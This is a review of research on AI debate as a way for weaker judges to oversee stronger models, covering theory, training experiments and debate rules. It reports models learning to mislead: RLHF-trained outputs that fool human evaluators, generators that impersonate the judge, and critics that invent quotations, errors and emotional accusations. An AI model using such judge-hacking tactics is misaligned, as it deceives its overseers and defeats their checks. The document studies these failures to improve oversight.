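In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. She and Christiano had wanted a way to tell long sound arguments from long obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate instead avoids rewarding unstable arguments of either kind. Barnes noted that this excludes proofs in which every step must be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that designers might require computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep the protocol for claims supported by many imperfect pieces of evidence.

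The evidence for such claims has to be independent. Three studies that rely on the same faulty data set don't give three separate reasons to believe a conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell when evidence isn't independent.

The guarantee for Bob also has practical limits. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, which is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. To show that a suitable strategy exists, the proof describes a procedure that repeatedly corrects Bob's probabilities against the truth. This procedure needs the right answers, so nobody can run it on a hard question. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good strategy.

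Alice and Bob must also have similar abilities. Irving acknowledged in the comments that a much stronger Alice might make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Another commenter asked what would happen if people systematically rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Bob could predict those ratings, but Alice could then choose subclaims whose ratings contradicted each other. Bob would lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic human bias was a big issue.

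### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play these roles. They used questions from QuALITY, the reading question collection that Michael and colleagues also used. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was the right answer. The prover broke this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover picked one to examine further. At the end, larger AI models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, and Guan and Hou took a majority vote over several checks.

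In the main experiment, the prover and the estimator both began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In each of up to 100 training rounds, the researchers ran three debates on every claim in a batch. They updated the estimator every round to reduce its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They updated the prover every fifth round, using reinforcement learning to reward it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

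Neither role learned to do its job well.

| What the theory needs | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| An estimator with reliable probabilities | Brier scores fluctuated without steady improvement, and accuracy stayed near 60% |
| A prover that learns to exploit the estimator's errors | Average reward stayed negative or near zero, and the prover barely changed from the original model |
| Subclaims that support the original claim | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
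| Accurate verdicts at the end | The AI judges' noisy verdicts produced rewards only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger one took four days to complete 120 training rounds, and the results were similarly poor. In one debate by the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage.

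Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from gradient-based training. They argue that the models' small size alone doesn't explain it, but their experiment can't separate the two causes. All the models were small by current standards, and the main prover received only about 20 rounds of updates. A prover that can't produce relevant subclaims doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, whatever the incentives.

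The researchers say their results don't refute the protocol. They kept the debates shallow and didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Training failed on ordinary questions before they could test whether the protocol protects against obfuscation. The result therefore suggests that the protocol may be hard to train, but provides little evidence about whether it would work once the models had learned their roles.

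### Which problem has appeared in AI debates?

A lone AI persuader can produce dozens of claims in one conversation, some of them false, which is the main ingredient of a Gish gallop. But neither the persuasion studies nor Liu and colleagues' test of verbosity measured a full gallop, in which an opponent knows which claims are false but has too little space to answer them. Debate experiments usually give both sides the same length limit, which restricts how many claims a galloper can make.

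Obfuscated arguments have appeared in debates between people but remain a theoretical concern in debates between AI systems. When Michael and colleagues report that consultants "obfuscated" evidence, they mean that the consultants kept relevant parts of the story from the judge. An opponent who has read the story can quote those parts, but wouldn't know what to quote against an obfuscated argument.

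The lack of examples of obfuscated arguments in AI debates isn't strong evidence that the problem is rare. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original work had lacked the statistical power to detect it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is likely to occur in some settings because it has appeared in human debates. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before relying on debate to reward the right behaviour.

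Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on debate, has proposed a way to look for the problem directly. Two debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and researchers could see whether that debater can find stable evidence.

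Barnes recommends well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and asks whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only want to show a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many debates, so they are pushed toward cheap, shallow ones. Shallow debates are less likely to contain an argument long enough to hide its flaw.

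## What happens when debaters are optimised to win over the judge?

Most of the AI debaters described so far were off-the-shelf models, but oversight by debate would train them on the judge's verdicts. According to the persuasiveness version of the central claim, this training should help the true side more than the false side. That prediction has held up fairly well when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. On mathematics problems, where the debaters and the judge see the same material, training has improved the answers, but critics have also learned to win with spurious objections.

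### Training without an opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when a model is trained to win human approval with no opponent arguing against it. They used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

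The rewards imitated human evaluation. For the reading task, the researchers used reward models trained on people's judgements, either of similar arguments or of chatbot replies in general. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

People then evaluated outputs from before and after training. The 35 readers could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. The ten programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

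| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions.

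The evaluators remained careful, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But after training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% of the full set for the original model's program.

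When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the harm came from errors in the reward, which optimisation magnified. The set-up resembles open consultancy, since the model chose which answer to defend. Training on the flawed reward made its wrong answers more convincing but did not make it choose them much less often.

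### Selecting persuasive arguments about a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the main early evidence that an opponent can reverse this effect. Its debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debate had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. Consultants had 300 words per round, so judges read at most 900 words under either procedure. Software marked the quotations that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those.

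The researchers made debaters more persuasive using two methods that involved no training and didn't use the correct answers. In best-of-N selection, a debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. In some cases, a model also criticised a draft and the debater revised it.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
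|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human judges were 21 people who had passed a selection phase, and they received no feedback on their verdicts during the test. Asking the debaters questions didn't make the judges more accurate. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

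To test the effect of persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters built from four language models. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending right answers, *C*, and another for defending wrong ones, *I*. If a debater faces a copy of itself, these ratings imply that the true side wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400)).

The true side wins 64% of the time when it leads by 100 points and 76% of the time when it leads by 200. The persuasiveness version therefore predicts that *C* − *I* grows as debaters become better overall, and in the tournament it did. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a stronger debater argued about a separate set of questions, even when the model that selected the arguments was different from the judge.

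In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is partly because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes them will be right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its accuracy could be at most 60%. Debate doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because the judge always has to decide against one of the debaters.

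The rising trend in debate is weaker evidence about the effects of training than it seems. It comes from the experiments with AI judges, and the choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than the selection of arguments did. A more capable model may both persuade better and find better quotations, so the trend is partly a comparison between more and less capable debaters. Arnesen and colleagues also consider the trend's direction ambiguous among the strongest debaters.

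### Learning to debate by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues tested the effect of training debaters to win, again using stories hidden from the judge. An earlier attempt in 2023 had found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. Arnesen's team started with a small Llama model trained to imitate debate transcripts, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the debate after each one and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

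They also trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts. Before that, it had sided with the consultant 72% of the time, a weakness consultants could easily have exploited.

Debate training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small increase but very unlikely to be due to chance. Consultancy training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate.

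After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debater's improvement carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o, while the consultant's carried over much less. Arnesen and colleagues infer that the consultant had learned what worked on one judge, whereas the debater had learned something more generally informative.

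These results support the persuasiveness version when revealing evidence is the best way to persuade. A verified quotation both helps the judge and wins votes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. When a persuader has no opponent, greater skill may even reduce truth's advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports a smaller advantage for truth with AI persuaders than with human ones, and suggests that it may shrink further as persuaders improve.

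### Training a critic when nothing is hidden

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a harder test that used mathematics problems similar to those in a demanding American school competition. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model served as both generator and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

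The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. They compared debate with a baseline in which the judge evaluated the generator's solution without a critic, and with training that directly rewarded correct final answers.

They defined reward hacking as a fall in how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Let *TP* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the right ones it rejects, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects and *FP* the wrong ones it accepts. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

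(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The coefficient equals 1 when every verdict is right and is about 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 8 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.73 and the coefficient is 0.68. Suppose the generator then learns to present its solutions so that the judge accepts 69 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.93 while the coefficient falls to 0.33, so someone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

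Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also wrote with false authority and declared difficult problems faulty. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

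| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% | Not the focus of the comparison |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two peaks. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues say their analysis overstates its statistical reliability because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. On a task with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

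Some of the stability might come from slower learning. To keep the two roles balanced, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. Slower learning alone could delay judge hacking, although it wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak.

### Critics who won by writing more

Debate worked in this experiment only after the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. For that judge and format, making both sides better at winning didn't favour the truth.

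They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. All three gave similar accuracy. The limits applied only to the objections the critic presented, and it could still reason privately for as long as it liked to look for errors. But a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players in some way.

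Even with the limits, critics didn't become reliable. They often identified steps that the generator had skipped, but they also quibbled over ambiguous wording and used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic error. Early in training, they frequently conceded that a solution was right, but later they rarely did. Some had instructions to be honest and confirm correct solutions and others to attack, but training produced the same behaviour in both, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

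Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because they would keep only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. By this standard, debate succeeds if it produces a good generator, even if the critic lies.

A generator can improve even when the judge is often wrong, because its incentive to be right depends on how much more often the judge accepts right solutions than wrong ones. Suppose that 70% of solutions are right. A lenient judge who accepts 95% of right solutions and 85% of wrong ones is correct 71% of the time, but a right solution earns only 0.10 more reward on average than a wrong one. If a harsh critic reduces those acceptance rates to 30% and 10%, the judge is correct only 48% of the time, but the difference in reward doubles to 0.20. If the critic's bluffs work equally well against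 right and wrong solutions, the generator gains nothing by being right.

### When a reply began to matter

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics exploited this by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge usually believed them.

The judge's verdicts matched the truth best with a critique and a rebuttal from the generator, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. The generator's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a generator almost as accurate as training with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

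This is some of the best evidence so far that rebuttals help when the opponent lies. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics seldom invented flaws. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit either with the ordinary judge. The rebuttals weren't always well argued, since the generator also used capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had seen arguments from both sides.

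Another test shows that knowing the truth isn't enough to persuade the judge of it. The researchers froze the generator and used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers don't know whether the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or the judge was too reluctant to change its mind. Either problem would weaken the central claim in practice.

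The researchers also instructed some generators to give wrong answers. Training overrode these instructions, and the generators reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. But a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model with a learned tendency to deceive might be harder to correct than one that was only given a bad instruction.

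### Why a similar experiment had a less reassuring result

At about the same time, another team trained debaters in a similar way on easier mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues summarise the result as rising accuracy alongside worsening reward hacking. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In longer debates, some critics first said that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the final speech, when the other side could no longer answer. The proposed solutions still continued to improve, and with the weaker of two judges they improved more than without a critic.

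Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the task and the models. The other team's model could solve most of the problems and evaluate most solutions before training. They think this led the other team to weaken it by shortening its reasoning, which left less to learn about mathematics or criticism. Their own models were more capable, their problems were harder, and they updated all of the models' parameters.

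The other team attributes the behaviour to the game's rules, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution, did not penalise it for lying, and gave it the last word. The same behaviour developed more slowly with a stronger judge, and the team expects it with other models and tasks. The team's main results come from a single training run for each set-up, so they are better evidence that the behaviour can occur than of how often it does.

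The two accounts are compatible, and the experiments disagree less than their summaries suggest. Kenton and colleagues' critics had the same one-sided incentive as the other team's, and also spoke last in the main version of the game. Before Kenton and colleagues set word limits, their critics dominated the judge too. The other team's critics could write several times as much as those limits allow. Length may explain much of the difference, but nobody has trained both sets of models under the same limits.

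### What a critique and a rebuttal each contribute

Training runs are expensive and change many things at once, so a July 2026 study by the research group Arcadia Alignment instead used best-of-N selection to separate the effects of the critique, the rebuttal and the pressure to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued both sides, and the main judge was a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 tasks were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

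For each task, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. They then worked backwards.

1. For each solution, they calculated how well it would do against a critic that picked the most damaging of *m* critiques.
2. They used that result as the solution's score.
3. They calculated how often a proposer that picked the highest-scoring of *n* solutions would end up with a correct one.

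They could increase the pressure on either side by raising *n* or *m*, without generating anything new. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of selecting the solution ranked *r* is (*r*/50)*ⁿ* − ((*r* − 1)/50)*ⁿ*. The top solution has a 2% chance when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20.

Without a critic, stronger selection made the judge more likely to accept the proposer's programs but made the programs less accurate. On the visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critique generally improved accuracy and reduced judge hacking on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and the puzzles but worsened them on proofs.

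The extra text doesn't explain all of this. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles than a proposer given the same amount of additional text for reasoning. On proofs, the extra reasoning helped more than debate.

Optimising the critic or the rebuttal made no clear difference. A critic that was only instructed to attack did about as well as one selected for winning, even though its instructions forbade it to concede. In a follow-up, Arcadia Alignment found that using several critiques helped mostly because averaging the judge's scores reduced noise. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates with rebuttals.

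Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In preliminary training runs, a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the generator. The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so it can't discover a trick that works on many questions. Training can discover such tricks, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that they may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A generator in training might therefore learn to defeat a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also used few questions and can't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

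One of its examples shows a winning critique. A proposed program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For a network made up of a central point and its two neighbours, the formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic checked this case and wrongly agreed with the formula, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. In another, the critic gave the answer as 4, and the proposer's chance fell to zero.

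The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches a neighbour and the second returns to the centre. Reaching the unvisited neighbour from there takes three more steps on average, because each attempt succeeds half the time and a failed attempt uses two steps going out and back. The winning critique had found a case that does break the formula, so the verdict was right, but the critique's own calculation was also wrong. A judge who can't do the calculation might be equally impressed by a false counterexample to a correct formula.

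### What mathematics and code leave untested

Researchers use mathematics and code because the answers can be checked, which lets them measure whether training produces true answers or only convincing ones. Checkable answers also make these tasks unusually favourable to an honest debater, who can settle the question in a few words by pointing to a wrong sum or a failing input that the judge can often verify. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to separate sound arguments from persuasive ones when a question is subjective or has no agreed answer. When the debate is about a policy recommendation or whether a research plan is promising, an honest debater may have no comparable error to point to.

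The task may also have been harder than necessary, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct rather than whether the reasoning was sound. A critic who found a real error might still lose if the answer happened to be right, so the judge sometimes had to solve the whole problem. This removes some of the advantage debate is supposed to gain from focusing on one disputed step.

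All the judges in the 2026 experiments were AI models. Kenton and colleagues think AI judges are realistic for training, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. But their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so the experiment can't show which weaknesses a much stronger system would find in a different kind of judge, such as a person.

The experiments also assume that the debaters compete. Kenton and colleagues note that two already misaligned AI systems could cooperate to fool the judge, and that debate training might prevent this only if it starts before such cooperation develops.

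To study questions without known answers, they suggest training debaters with a small judge and measuring progress with a larger one not used in training. This would reveal tricks that work only on the smaller judge. But if both judges were prone to accept the same kind of false argument, measured performance would improve as the debaters learned to exploit that weakness.

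## Which rules of debate blunt persuasive falsehoods?

Designers who can't remove a judge's weaknesses can still limit how debaters exploit them. Each debate rule is meant to weaken the dishonest side, but most rules also hinder the honest side somewhat. Researchers can only tell whether a rule helps by comparing similar debates with and without it, which they have seldom done.

### Quotations checked by machine

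If only the debaters can see a text, a dishonest debater can invent support for its answer. To prevent this, software compares each quotation with the text and marks exact matches.

Khan and colleagues tested this rule by itself. GPT-4-Turbo debated and judged questions about hidden stories in three formats: arguments without quotations, quotations without arguments, and both together. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because the dishonest side could lie more easily, and much more accurate with quotations alone. On these questions, letting debaters explain their evidence helped the false side more than the true one. The researchers kept the explanations anyway because people find debates with explanations more natural to read.

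The test used one AI judge, now outdated, and questions that could be answered from a text. Quotations alone would probably work less well when the answer depends on how several passages fit together. Marking quotations as verified or unverified also wasn't fully effective, since AI judges sometimes accepted unverified ones despite instructions not to. Designers could delete the unverified quotations instead.

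An honest debater is at a disadvantage when it can't quote a source for what it knows. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates in other fields could draw on simulators or experimental data, but they note that a model may also know things that no tool can easily verify. Irving and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether the coin landed heads if nobody can reveal it.

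### Losing for one proven lie

Under a stricter rule, a debater loses if the judge catches it in a lie. This targets invented facts and Gish gallops.

In 2019 debate research at OpenAI, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. Strong evidence that a debater had lied was then enough to decide the debate. They argue that spotting a lie can be much easier than weighing two whole cases.

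The assumption is false if both debaters lie. The researchers reply that this doesn't change optimal play, because if complete honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best debaters will be honest however the judge decides between two liars. They are less sure about training, because a debater that becomes slightly more honest might still lose as often as before, and then training would not reward further honesty.

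Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because their debaters could make honest mistakes and judges couldn't always tell whether someone had lied. Even without it, judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led to wrong verdicts, such as when an honest debater had misread the story or a dishonest one convinced the judge that the other had lied. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

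No experiment has compared the strict rule with a lenient one. The strict rule's value depends on how much more often judges believe that a dishonest debater lied than that an honest one did. Suppose judges believe the dishonest debater lied in 40% of debates and the honest one in 10%. Then four out of five debaters they believe lied are dishonest. If dishonest debaters learn to make false accusations that judges believe in 40% of debates, the two rates are equal, and a judge's belief that a debater lied is no longer evidence that the debater is dishonest.

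### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

Barnes and colleagues began with free-form debates about physics, which didn't work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent asked what "density varying" meant, then raised a new question. Judges found it hard to track which objections a debater had answered.

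The researchers replaced this format with rounds that narrow the dispute.

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, using at most 250 characters.
2. Each lists objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
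5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its round limit, the judge decides the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

An evasive debater now has to accept an objection or risk losing the debate over it. But dishonest debaters found ways around this rule too. One was to make claims that were each true but misleading together, so Barnes and Christiano let debaters dispute whether the claims as a whole supported the answer. Another was to keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached anything the judge could decide. They responded by deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

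The rule's main limitation is that it fails against obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater can't narrow the dispute to a flaw it can't find. Shorter extracts also leave out context the judge may need.

These debates show that the evasions happen, but not how much narrowing improves accuracy. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They gave up statistical comparisons with a baseline so they could revise the rules faster, and did most of the testing themselves. Michael and colleagues used free-form debates, with good results, and recommend that format for future work. Their questions were about stories rather than physics, so the two studies don't show which format is better.

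### Cross-examining an earlier copy

When a debate narrows to one short claim, a dishonest debater can change what the claim means. Barnes and colleagues show this with prime numbers. Suppose a debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It claims that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 if its opponent disputes the first count, or 5 and 7 if its opponent disputes the second. Each count is defensible on its own, but together they include 5 twice.

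Cross-examination makes the debater commit to one meaning. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about which claim the debate has moved on to. In the example, the copy defines "between 5 and 10" as greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so the second count is wrong. If the copy had included 5, the opponent could have objected that the two ranges overlap. If different copies gave different answers, the opponent could show the judge the contradiction.

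The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. The judge sees only the exchange the questioner selects, and the question and answer are limited to 200 characters each.

In the physics debates, even a term as simple as "the iceberg" could be ambiguous. A debater could use it to mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air trapped inside, depending on which part of its argument was under attack. The switch was hard to explain in 250 characters. Judges couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters were sometimes ambiguous too.

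In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. Debaters with unlimited computing power could settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE and covers questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. The practical evidence is weaker. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but didn't compare debates with and without it. They couldn't copy their human debaters, so they proposed two substitutes. The first lets debaters return to an earlier point whenever an answer surprises the opponent, which depends on good faith. In the second, which they hadn't tested, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

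AI debaters are easy to copy, but the main experiments with them, such as those by Khan et al. and Kenton et al., didn't include cross-examination.

This rule can also hurt an honest debater, because the questioner may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest copy words its answer badly 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will be badly worded.

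Training may also be unstable. A debater gains if its copies can coordinate with each other while staying unpredictable to the copies its opponent can consult. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium. If they are right, the hope that both debaters tell the truth in every equilibrium offers no reassurance.

### Making overconfidence expensive

Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring to discourage false certainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, while its opponent says 99.99%. If the judge picks the debater whose number is closer to the outcome, the opponent wins 98% of the time.

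They propose a scoring rule that penalises a debater more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For example, the score could be the base-2 logarithm of that probability. The overconfident debater would then score about 0.03 points more than the honest one if the claim is true and about 7.6 fewer if it is false. On average, it would score about 0.12 points fewer.

This rule would help an honest debater who is right but not certain, but only if the debaters maximise their average score rather than their number of wins, and the judge decides correctly whether the claim was true. The researchers present no separate test of this rule.

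### Questions from the judge

A judge's questions can draw out evidence that a speaker would rather omit. Michael and colleagues think such questions probably helped their debates succeed where earlier ones had failed, but their experiment didn't test the effect of the questions separately.

In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to direct the debate toward whatever the judge was unsure about. In a larger test with 400 questions, AI judges did worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters. Perhaps questioning didn't help because the opponent was already raising the most important points.

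Questions may be more useful when there is only one speaker. In consultancy, the AI judge became more accurate with more rounds of questions and answers, because consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing. But the extra rounds also gave consultants more chances to contradict themselves or reveal evidence, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement.

The judge's questions risk revealing what the judge believes. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, both sides could even see the judge's current probabilities. This information can help an honest debater correct a misunderstanding or a dishonest one encourage it.

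### Speaking order and length

In the physics debates, a dishonest debater often framed the problem misleadingly and then made true statements within that framing. An honest debater did worse when it could only attack this framing than when it presented its own case. Barnes and colleagues therefore had both sides write their opening arguments at the same time, so that neither side alone decided how the problem was framed.

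Simultaneous speeches also prevent one side from having the last word. But neither side can respond to the other until the next round, and nobody can answer the final speeches. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debaters speaking simultaneously and in turn.

One side still has to appear first on the page. Khan and colleagues had AI judges read each debate twice, with the positions swapped, so that both sides got the same advantage from order. Swapping can't make a poor judge accurate, though. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's verdicts depended heavily on the order, and they were right only about half the time across both orders.

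Length limits are meant to counter both Gish gallops and judges' preference for longer speeches. Khan and colleagues measured that preference in a tournament where two models wrote speeches of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and the judge gave longer speeches higher ratings. This shows why a limit might be needed, but not whether one makes verdicts more accurate. Kenton and colleagues' training runs are more direct evidence, since accuracy collapsed when critics had no length limit.

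A length limit can also be too tight for an honest debater to define its terms, as happened in the physics debates. The 250-character limit partly caused the problem that cross-examination was supposed to solve.

More rounds don't necessarily help either. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate after the second. In Michael and colleagues' study, by contrast, human judges sometimes stopped too early. The best number of rounds may therefore depend on the judge.

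### Letting the critic agree

A critic forced to attack a correct answer must argue for a falsehood. The original debate game and the experiments by Elasky and colleagues avoid this by letting the two sides agree.

The experiments compared this kind of debate with consultancy but not with a debate where the critic had to disagree, so they don't show how much the freedom to agree contributed. That freedom also has a disadvantage, because if the critic makes the same mistake as the proposer, the judge hears two systems endorse a wrong answer and none oppose it.

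Even if the rules let a critic agree with a correct solution, training may teach it not to. Suppose a solution is right, and a judge gives it 90% of the votes if the critic agrees and 60% if the critic invents a convincing flaw. In a zero-sum game, the critic gets a reward of 0.1 for agreeing and 0.4 for lying. Kenton and colleagues' critics largely stopped conceding during training. Designers would have to reward honest agreement separately to preserve it, which is difficult when they don't know which answers are right.

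### Tools that check some of the claims

In a small 2026 experiment, an AI judge did worse when it could check only a few claims than when it could check none, even though a fact-checking tool should make it harder to deceive the judge with invented claims.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They argued about 106 questions on three fictional continents, and only they could read the continents' descriptions. Each question had three debates. After reading a debate, the judge could ask another copy of Llama 3.3 70B whether the description supported particular claims. This checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The researcher tested one judge as large as the debaters and one with 8 billion parameters.

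| Claims the judge could check | False side's win rate, 70B judge | False side's win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

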